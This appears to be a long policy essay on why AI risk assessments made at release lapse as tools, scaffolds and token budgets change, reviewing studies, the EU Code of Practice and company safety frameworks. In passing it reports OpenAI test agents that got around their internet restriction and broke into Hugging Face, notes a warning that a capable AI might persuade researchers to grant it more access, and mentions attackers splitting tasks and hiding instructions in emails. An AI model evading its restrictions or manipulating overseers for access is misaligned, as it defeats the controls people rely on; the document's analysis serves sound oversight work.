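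An eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

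Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks. Of the 76 without, 5 (6.6%) did.

So few people succeeded that this comparison can't rule out a substantial effect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

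Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

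Some of the obstacles had little to do with the models' knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI similarly thought its mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months.

The trial tested chat assistance from mid-2025 models, and the participants had to do everything else themselves. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, or of what happens once people add scaffolding and tools, such as software that automates laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments with an early version of such automation, in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

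Models seem to help novices much more with work on a computer. In another study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet, but all the tasks were on screen. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the studies measured different things. They also cite an argument that people exaggerate the difficulty of the manual work, and that trials like this one therefore understate the risk.

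### Where ability is the missing link

A test that understates capability also understates risk if a lack of ability was preventing the harm. This is often plausible in computer security, where an agent can do most of the work with the same kinds of tools it uses in tests, attempts are cheap, and some people already want to carry out attacks. If better scaffolding doubles the agent's success rate in tests, the risk has probably risen too, though defenders may keep harm from rising nearly as much as the score.

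Higher scores are weaker evidence of higher risk in biology, where the inference depends on who is using the model. Chan and colleagues think that a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks the practical skill. An organised group can combine the same information with people and equipment it already has. A state starts from a high level, so it gains less in relative terms, but even a small improvement may matter more in its hands. An evaluator who finds that a model scores 20 points higher with better tools therefore learns less about the danger from a lone novice than from a group with a laboratory.

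A more accurate capability score may not help at all with accidents. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Better elicitation would have raised the models' scores without revealing the open connection.

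## Whether a model's risk can be fixed at release

Incidents like Anthropic's suggest that a developer can't settle a model's risk at release, because the risk depends partly on conditions other people choose later.

### The argument step by step

1. A system's risk depends on its affordances, scaffold and inference compute as well as on the model's weights.
2. These conditions change after release, and people other than the developer often choose them.
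3. Nobody can afford tests that bound the risk under every future combination of conditions.
4. A finding made at release therefore holds only for the conditions that the evaluators tested, and it lapses when someone exceeds them.

There is good evidence that a model's risk depends on more than its weights, at least where harm requires long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 broke into 3 of 40 simulated networks with a plain shell and 37 with better software around it. That software can also change soon after a model's release. Auto-GPT, which someone outside OpenAI built on GPT-4, appeared 16 days after OpenAI released the model.

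Tests at release may not be able to bound a model's risk, because too many different agents can be built from it. Ten tools that a user can switch on or off give 1,024 possible sets of tools. With five scaffolds and four token budgets, that makes 20,480 set-ups, and running 100 tasks once in each would take about 2 million runs. At $10 a run, the tests would cost about $20 million, and they still wouldn't cover scaffolds written after release.

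Evaluators could avoid most of this work by testing only the most powerful set-up, but only if every weaker one were less dangerous. That is often a fair assumption about capability, though Vercel's agent did better with 2 tools than with 15. It is a poor assumption about behaviour, since GLM-5.2 carried out harmful instructions over four times as often in one harness as in another. Evaluators also can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet.

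Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. When a model fails a task, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to draw it out. A model that has part of each skill needed for an attack might also learn the rest from documents it reads while working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists the inability to anticipate all future failures among the main limitations of testing before deployment.

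An old test result becomes weaker evidence as the new set-up moves further from the tested ones, but it rarely becomes worthless. For example, the GPT-4 agents that completed only the easiest of twelve tasks in 2023 would probably not have become dangerous if someone had given them a calculator.

Even if new access changes a system's risk, repeating the assessment is worthwhile only if it might change a decision that someone can still make, and if the harm it could prevent justifies the cost. Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 and finding a danger would prevent a $50 million loss. The assessment pays for itself if the chance of finding one is above 0.2%. Changing the colour of an agent's chat window wouldn't justify a new assessment, but giving it the password to a company's bank account might.

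*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that assessment should continue because new tools or responsibilities can leave earlier findings incomplete. It adds that the value of assessment depends on whether the results influence decisions.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published a framework in November 2023 that helps to make the argument precise. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish three sets of things that a system can do:

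- Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with its current affordances and in its current environment.
- Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with any further affordances that it could eventually obtain from there.
- Its *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical affordances, whether or not it can obtain them.

Let *B*(*a*) be the set of behaviours a system could show with affordances *a*, and let *a*₀ be the affordances it has now. The system's contextual capabilities are *B*(*a*₀). Its reachable capabilities are the union of *B*(*a*) over every *a* it could get to from *a*₀, and its absolute capabilities are the union over every possible *a*.

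A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it can't do so until someone loads it onto a computer. In another example from Sharkey and colleagues, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities.

The distinction between contextual and reachable capabilities matters for tests because evaluators often measure what an agent does with the tools they gave it. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access. When the test began, the break-in was outside their contextual capabilities but within their reachable ones, because they found a way around the restriction. Sharkey and colleagues had warned that a sufficiently capable system might need only a terminal connected to its researchers, because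 it could persuade them to give it more access.

Their main recommendation is that an auditor examine any proposal to change a system's affordances. Such changes include new tools and scaffolds, weaker guardrails, and wider distribution, including the release of weights. The audit would involve risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and its depth would increase with the system's absolute capabilities and its affordances. Developers would also widen access in stages, moving to each new stage only after judging it safe. Their list of what determines a system's affordances leaves out inference compute, though a larger token budget is clearly a resource that helps an agent affect the world.

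Sharkey and colleagues apply these terms to systems, which include a model's standing instructions and any database it searches. A model that can't hack might learn how from software documentation in its prompt, and they count this as a change in the system's absolute capabilities. A new tool changes only its contextual or reachable capabilities. A scaffold often brings new prompts and new tools together, so the two kinds of change are hard to separate, but they recommend a new audit in either case.

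They also accept that behavioural tests cannot conclusively rule out a capability. They hoped researchers would eventually be able to read a model's abilities from its internal workings, but in 2023 they thought the methods for this were inadequate.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose the shop with the faulty invoicing program puts a model on its website to answer customers' questions. The shop later gives the same model the passwords to its mailbox and payment account. A payments company then runs 1,000 copies of this agent, each for a different shop and still with the same weights.

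| Deployment | What it can do now | What it could reach from there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Write text to customers | Whatever it can get a customer to do |
| Agent with passwords | Read and send email, pay refunds | Other accounts whose passwords it can reset by email |
| 1,000 copies of the agent | The same work at 1,000 shops | A shared effort, if the copies can communicate |

The chat service can tell a customer the wrong refund policy, but a person has to act on the mistake before any money moves. The agent can pay the refund itself. It also reads emails from strangers, who may hide instructions in them. A test of the chat service would cover neither problem. The mailbox password may matter more than the payment password, because many websites let anyone who can read a person's email reset that person's password.

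Running many copies of an agent turns rare mistakes into regular ones. If each copy makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 tasks and handles ten tasks a day, a single copy will make one about every 1,000 days, while a thousand copies together will make about one a day.

The copies also share their flaws. If a stranger's trick had an independent 1% chance of working at each shop, it would work at about ten of the 1,000, and almost never at more than 25. But the copies have the same weights and scaffold, so the outcomes are not independent. In the extreme case, the expected number of victims is still ten, but the trick has a 1% chance of working at all 1,000 shops on the same morning and a 99% chance of working at none.

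Testing one copy of a model many times can reveal a rare error, but it can't show what happens when copies share discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports no consensus on how to infer real-world effects from capability tests, particularly when many agents together produce those effects.

### Safeguards in the model, the deployment or the company

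Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where it will be used. One of their examples is a phishing email that asks the recipient to click a link before a deadline. The email itself is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked page, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

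They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and someone could present the summaries misleadingly. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want testers to attack models, but mainly to warn defenders early about what attackers will soon be able to do. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think the argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

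The argument is strongest when a harmful request looks just like a harmless one. It is weaker when an agent does more of the job, because an agent that writes the email, builds the linked page and collects the passwords has much of the context that a model asked only for the email lacks. An attacker can still withhold that context by splitting up the work, as the group that used Claude for espionage did.

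Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used. He argues that choosing between them takes careful judgement, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes both kinds, from training techniques to access controls and help for outside defenders.

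The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think work on the model is useless, and O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene. A safeguard built into the weights can be the best one available even if the model's risk varies between deployments.

Removing dangerous material from the training data, a method studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is probably the best example of a safeguard built into a model's weights, because users can't easily teach a model what it never learned. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude from recent research that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models patched after training. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool supplies, so even this safeguard may fail when someone connects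 a new tool.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that regulation focus on the large companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. They compare AI with banking and medicine. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions don't usually make it riskier, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

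Rules that apply only to models trained with a lot of computation can also miss dangers that come from combining models. A system of hundreds of small models might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the computation threshold. A skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, however it combines its models.

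Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would bring OpenAI under the rules but not a shop that gives its passwords to an agent. They expect large developers, or companies acting for them, to control most widely used systems. They admit that their approach may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers and users, and say they don't have a very good answer for that.

Sharkey and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor start from similar premises but would focus their efforts differently. Defences outside the model have an advantage when many people could cause the same harm with different models, since an email scanner can check a message regardless of which model wrote it. Auditing an agent before giving it access is more useful when the access itself creates the danger. Once an agent has the password to a bank account, there may be little to stop a bad payment.

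### Whether a worst-case test can set a ceiling

A developer might answer this argument by testing the most dangerous version of the model that anyone is likely to build. If even that version is below the danger level, the versions that later users build should be too. OpenAI tried this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with strong training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until it almost never refused unsafe requests. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises, with access to a command line.

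The biology training substantially raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. Training on hacking made no clear difference. The team also tried training the model on successful examples and having it choose the best of several actions at each step, but no such method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level of risk, and the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

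This is good evidence that more training of the same kind would not have made gpt-oss much better at hacking. It is weaker evidence of a limit on the model's hacking ability, because many of its failures were not specific to hacking. It waited too long for slow commands, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches. A better scaffold can sometimes correct such mistakes. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used only basic scaffolds, and they cite Incalmo, the software that helped Claude Sonnet 4 break into simulated networks. Their model completed none of their simulated networks without hints, and they did not test it with similar software.

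Repeated attempts could also raise the result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

OpenAI had an advantage over most attackers because it used its own training methods. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, publishing the weights puts attackers in much the same position as evaluators. Attackers can also keep trying as methods improve. A worst-case test can support a decision to release a model, but its estimate of the maximum risk may become too low once outsiders' methods surpass those used in the test.

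### Small gains and frequent changes

Another objection is that later changes may not matter much. METR, for example, found that commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage over its own simpler ones. Barnett and Thiergart think future models may rely less on scaffolds, though they call this very uncertain. If they are right, a capability score from a careful test will stay accurate for longer.

Better agent skills could make scaffolds less important, but new access would still matter, perhaps even more. A model that can already operate a computer well needs no special software to make use of a new password.

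A stable capability score also wouldn't guarantee stable behaviour. Gringras suggests that if developers train models to behave safely when they answer questions directly, that behaviour may depend on the setting. This is only a hypothesis, since Gringras did not have access to the models' training data.

Frequent changes can also make it impractical to reassess an agent each time. If a developer changes a scaffold every week and a full assessment takes three weeks, assessing every change would take 156 weeks of testing a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it makes little sense to require major disclosures after every minor change. They suggest that developers report on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, and also report major decisions made between those dates.

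The regular reports matter because small changes can add up. Fifty updates that each raise a score by half a point will raise it by 25 points, even if none looks important alone. Reporting major decisions helps with sudden changes, such as giving an agent control of a bank account the day after a regular report.

Telling a major decision from a minor one requires some standard of materiality, and a developer who wants to avoid a delay has a reason to call a change minor. The need for a standard is a good objection to reassessing every new grant, but it doesn't make a model's risk any more fixed. Sharkey and colleagues can accept the objection without giving up their framework, since they want the depth of an audit to depend on capabilities and affordances.

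### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes models with published weights as having "no undo button". Later versions can fix a flaw, but only for people who choose to install them.

Any later assessment can therefore do much less to prevent harm, though the model's risk can still change. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower danger thresholds for models with open weights than for models they will continue to control. Developers should also test what skilled people could make the model do after changing it, not only the version they plan to publish.

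One skilled group can increase the risk posed by everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of a model's developer. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove safety training if a professional team has already published a version of the model without it. Many current safeguards are also easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making them forget dangerous knowledge.

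This problem mostly concerns the strongest open models. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much to be put in one risk category. But the strongest have come close to the best closed models on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

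A release's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do, is often a useful measure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it, and by this standard publishing one more weak model adds very little risk. But small increases can add up. If ten releases each beat the last by 3 points, the best public model improves by 30 points, although each developer could say that its own release changed little. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

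Developers can release a model in stages, which lets them learn from early use while they can still change their minds. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

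Testing after publication can still help others prepare. If someone finds that a published model can exploit a common flaw, software companies can fix it, and websites that host the model can remove their copies. Better defences can also make a model less dangerous than it was at release. Tse and colleagues count society's ability to withstand harm as part of the threshold, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another.

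### What precaution adds, and what it costs

Someone who compares expected values would publish the weights if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 100 but carry a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would do damage worth 800. The expected value of publishing now is 100 − 80, or 20.

Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, which reduces the benefits to 90, and that testing during the year would certainly reveal any danger. The developer then publishes only if the model is safe, and the expected value is 0.9 × 90, or 81. Even if testing had only a 50% chance of finding the danger, waiting would be worth 45.5.

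A developer who keeps control of the weights may have less reason to wait. Suppose withdrawing the model when the danger appears limits the damage to 80. Even if the developer then loses all the benefits, releasing the model now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80, or 82, slightly more than waiting. An expected-value comparison can therefore favor delay for open weights simply because the developer can't take them back.

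In this example, with a test that always works, waiting is better if the chance of a hidden danger is above about 1.4%, and publishing is better if it is below. Current evaluations can't reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance. When nobody knows the probability, precautionary reasoning puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the irreversible step. Sharkey and colleagues apply this rule when they say that developers should not publish weights unless they can show that the risks are small enough.

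Precaution also does harm when the danger isn't there. If the true chance of danger in this example is 1%, publishing is worth 92 and waiting is worth 89.1. That difference represents losses for people who could have used the model. Open weights let hospitals keep private data on their own computers, help outside researchers check a developer's claims, and make it easier to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can also use them to find and repair faults, so delay may leave some people less safe.

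Tests can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent, so a very strict rule would stop almost all publication, including that of weak models that add almost nothing to what attackers already have. Tse and colleagues avoid this by asking for the most intensive checks on models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks on models well below them. Delaying a release also helps less if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, because an attacker can download that one instead.

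## What should trigger a fresh assessment, and what current rules require

A developer that still controls a released model can act on a new assessment's findings, so it has to decide when to do one. Suppose it released a model as a chat service with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It now wants to give the model a web browser, users' stored passwords and 50 million tokens per task, without further training. AISI found that a budget increase of this size let the best models complete much longer hacking tasks, so the developer has good reason to think the change matters.

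### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Small changes that add up | Sudden changes, until the date arrives | Repeat tests of models that haven't changed |
| Added training compute | New models and long retraining | New tools, scaffolds and token budgets | Very little, since developers know how much they use |
| A jump in measured capability | Improvements from any cause, if the tests cover them | New access and changes in behaviour | Regular tests with many tasks |
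| A change in affordances or scaffold | New powers, before anyone uses them | Changes the developer doesn't know about | Frequent assessments and disputes about which changes matter |
| An incident | Dangers that earlier tests overlooked | Harm that nobody notices | The harm itself |

If assessments happen every six months, a change made at a random time goes unassessed for three months on average. The agent in the example would have the passwords all that time.

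A trigger based on training compute would miss the change, because the developer did no training. It could also miss important retraining, since Davidson and colleagues found that small amounts of extra training can improve a model considerably. Training compute is more useful for deciding which models need close attention. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the chairs who drafted the EU's code for such models wrote that this threshold may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models, but warned that this might soon change.

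A trigger based on a jump in measured capability would detect the effect of the browser and the extra tokens only if someone tested the model with them. Chance can also set it off. If an evaluator runs 100 tasks before a change and 100 different ones after it, and the true success rate is 50% both times, the score will still rise by 5 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 tasks per test, this happens only about 1% of the time, but the tests cost ten times as much.

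The change in affordances is the trigger that best fits the example, because the developer knows about the browser, the passwords and the tokens before any customer uses them. However, it works only for changes that someone proposes. Nobody had proposed to give Anthropic's models internet access during their hacking tests, so this trigger would not have helped. In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), deployment audits cover access that a developer grants on purpose, and security audits cover access that it grants by accident.

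Incidents can reveal dangers that none of the other triggers would. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the highest danger level for hacking. Including near misses in the trigger prompts reassessment sooner. OpenAI staff had noticed a warning sign more than a month before the break-in, and a reassessment then might have stopped the tests in time.

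### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals more directly with changes after release than the other rules discussed here. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance in other ways. The Act's duties that the Code covers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules on systemic risk.

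The chapter covers models, not the systems that people build from them, but it defines a model broadly enough to include versions with access to different tools. Developers who sign the Code also accept that their assessments should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

Before releasing a model, developers must elicit its capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and test it with scaffolds and tools that match those they expect it to have in use. The Code lists test-time compute, scaffolding and tools among the things evaluators can adapt. Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

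The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with this standard. It records details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results that count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. Outsiders need such details to tell whether a test resembled the product customers later received.

The European Commission's Code provides for two levels of testing after release. Developers must run the lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points based on, for example, "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Because these are only examples, a developer could base its trigger points on time and training compute alone, but it would have to describe and justify that choice in its safety framework.

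The rule for a full reassessment is stricter. Before release, a developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must later update its report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", as well as changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses and better methods of evaluation.

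The Code also requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if it hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it at the top of the developer's range within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model that has already passed. The Code therefore uses all five kinds of trigger in some form.

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish any required reassessment before offering the new version to customers. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of them. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. The developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

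The Code sets no number of points or tokens above which a change counts as material. Any fixed number would sometimes be wrong, since a few extra points matter more near a danger threshold than far below it. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it may lose sales if it delays a product for reassessment.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for severe risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI commits to testing models with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and the most capable system settings, to approximate what an attacker could achieve. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. It also says it watches for better elicitation methods and reassesses its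 tests "as needed".

Besides new models, the framework covers any agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially advances the limit of what AI can do. It also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes an earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A browser with stored passwords is plausibly such a feature. The clause doesn't mention token budgets, so it is less clear whether a twentyfold increase in the budget would count on its own.

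The new deployment must also have a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't cover. In unclear cases, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

OpenAI already defines some of its thresholds for models with tools. The highest level for hacking, Critical, describes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accordingly describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". If a model has reached Critical on this basis, giving it a browser can't raise its level. The browser may still require new safeguards, because OpenAI's safeguards reports cover how harm could occur in a particular deployment.

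OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company still used the existing framework's thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later.

OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers model reporting, incident response and the company's risk levels, among other things. When it was published in May, OpenAI (2026) said the document applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California's law and the EU Code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

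### California's law and other company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies as they stood in December 2025. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. Those seven policies, as well as Magic's and Naver's, also covered when or how often to test. The policies of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA included neither.

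Naver and Magic show why companies need both commitments. Frequent tests with weak scaffolds can underestimate a model every time, and the result of a single test goes out of date even if the elicitation was thorough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its danger thresholds as levels at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because the definition includes "systems", an agent could cross a threshold that the bare model doesn't. In the version METR reviewed, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used capability thresholds to determine when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so its wording is no longer a guide to what the company must do.

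California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. METR quotes the clause on thresholds, which requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The clause refers to the model and doesn't mention tools, scaffolds or inference compute, but a developer could still count what the model does with tools as one of its capabilities and say so in its framework.

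A threshold also doesn't specify when a developer should test again. Two companies could both treat the ability to break into a bank as dangerous, but one might test for it after adding each new tool and the other only before releasing a new model. Under this clause, the legal effect of giving a model a browser depends heavily on what the developer has promised to do.

### One change under three rules

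These rules differ in how they treat the change in the example, and much depends on who makes it. A developer might sell the browser, passwords and larger budget as a new product, or a customer might write a scaffold that supplies the browser and passwords and pay for more tokens.

| Rule | What the wording covers | If the developer makes the change | If a customer makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
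| EU Code of Practice | Tools, scaffolds and inference compute | Full reassessment before release, if the change materially undermines the earlier explanation | The same test, but within a reasonable time after the developer learns of the change |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tools, scaffolds and new features, but not token budgets by name | New assessment if the earlier reports no longer apply and the model might cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | No specific duty, but OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed" |
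| SB 53's clause on thresholds | The model's capabilities | Depends on the developer's published framework | Depends on the developer's published framework |

The change is very close to the Code's example of a material change, which includes both tools and inference compute. The Code doesn't mention stored passwords, but they clearly add to what the agent can affect. A developer that had tested only the chat service would struggle to argue that its earlier explanation still held.

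A developer could avoid much of the work of a fresh assessment by testing the model's capabilities thoroughly before release. For example, if the original assessment had given the model a browser, working passwords and 50 million tokens, the developer's explanation might still hold, and the European Commission's Code doesn't require developers to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate.

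OpenAI's framework would probably also cover the change if OpenAI made it, since the company assessed ChatGPT agent with its new tools before release. Coverage is less certain for a model far below every threshold, because the framework doesn't apply if the browser and extra tokens have no plausible chance of taking the model over one. Such an agent could still use stored passwords to empty a customer's bank account, but OpenAI reserves the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and handles smaller harms by other means.

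### What developers can see of customers' scaffolds

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see part of a customer's scaffold. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a list of available actions and the results of earlier ones, so a new browser tool would appear in that text. The developer also counts tokens to bill for them, so it would notice if a customer's typical task grew from 2 million tokens to 40 million.

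Passwords are harder for the model's developer to spot, because a careful programmer will have the scaffold fill them in on the login page so they never enter the prompt. The developer would see the model ask to log in to an account, but might not know whether the account belonged to a test system or a real bank. A customer can also divide a task among models from several developers, none of whom sees the whole job. If the customer runs a model with published weights on its own machines, the developer sees nothing.

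The European Commission's Code reflects this limit by requiring developers to document how others have built their model into larger systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". On its own, this rule would give developers a reason not to look. The Code reduces that incentive by also requiring them to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and public forums, and analysing usage records while protecting privacy. Watching repositories would probably have revealed Auto-GPT quickly, since its developer had published it, but it would not have revealed the private framework that the espionage group built around Claude.

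Developers can also ask the companies that build on their models for information. The Code's signatories recognise that cooperation with these companies may involve agreements to share it. A developer could, for example, require customers to report when they give an agent control of payments. Honest customers would mostly comply, which would help prevent accidents, but criminals would ignore the requirement.

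The customer usually knows best what access an agent has, while the developer knows much more about how the model behaves in general. The shop in the earlier example, for instance, knows that its agent can pay refunds and read its email. A useful assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, but the shop can limit refunds to £50 without knowing how the model was trained.

### Short tests that lead to full ones

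Neither developers nor customers have time for a full assessment after every change. The European Commission's Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that changed its scaffold every week could run a one-day test each time. If five of those tests a year led to a full 20-day assessment, testing would take 152 working days a year, compared with 1,040 if every change got a full assessment.

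OpenAI already has a system of this kind. The company compares scores from automated tests with warning levels it has set in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, is safely below it, or needs deeper investigation, such as tests by outside experts or a laboratory study. Under the Code, developers similarly use the results of lighter tests, monitoring and incident reports to decide whether to extend an assessment or begin a full one. METR's (2025) template policy for companies following the Code also sets trigger points for both levels of testing.

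The short test has to use the new set-up. If the developer in the example ran its usual automated questions through the old chat service, the scores wouldn't change, and it would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. At $10 a run, testing the new agent on 100 tasks with the larger token budget would cost only about $1,000 in computation. Preparing realistic accounts for the agent to log in to, and reading what it did with them, would probably cost more.

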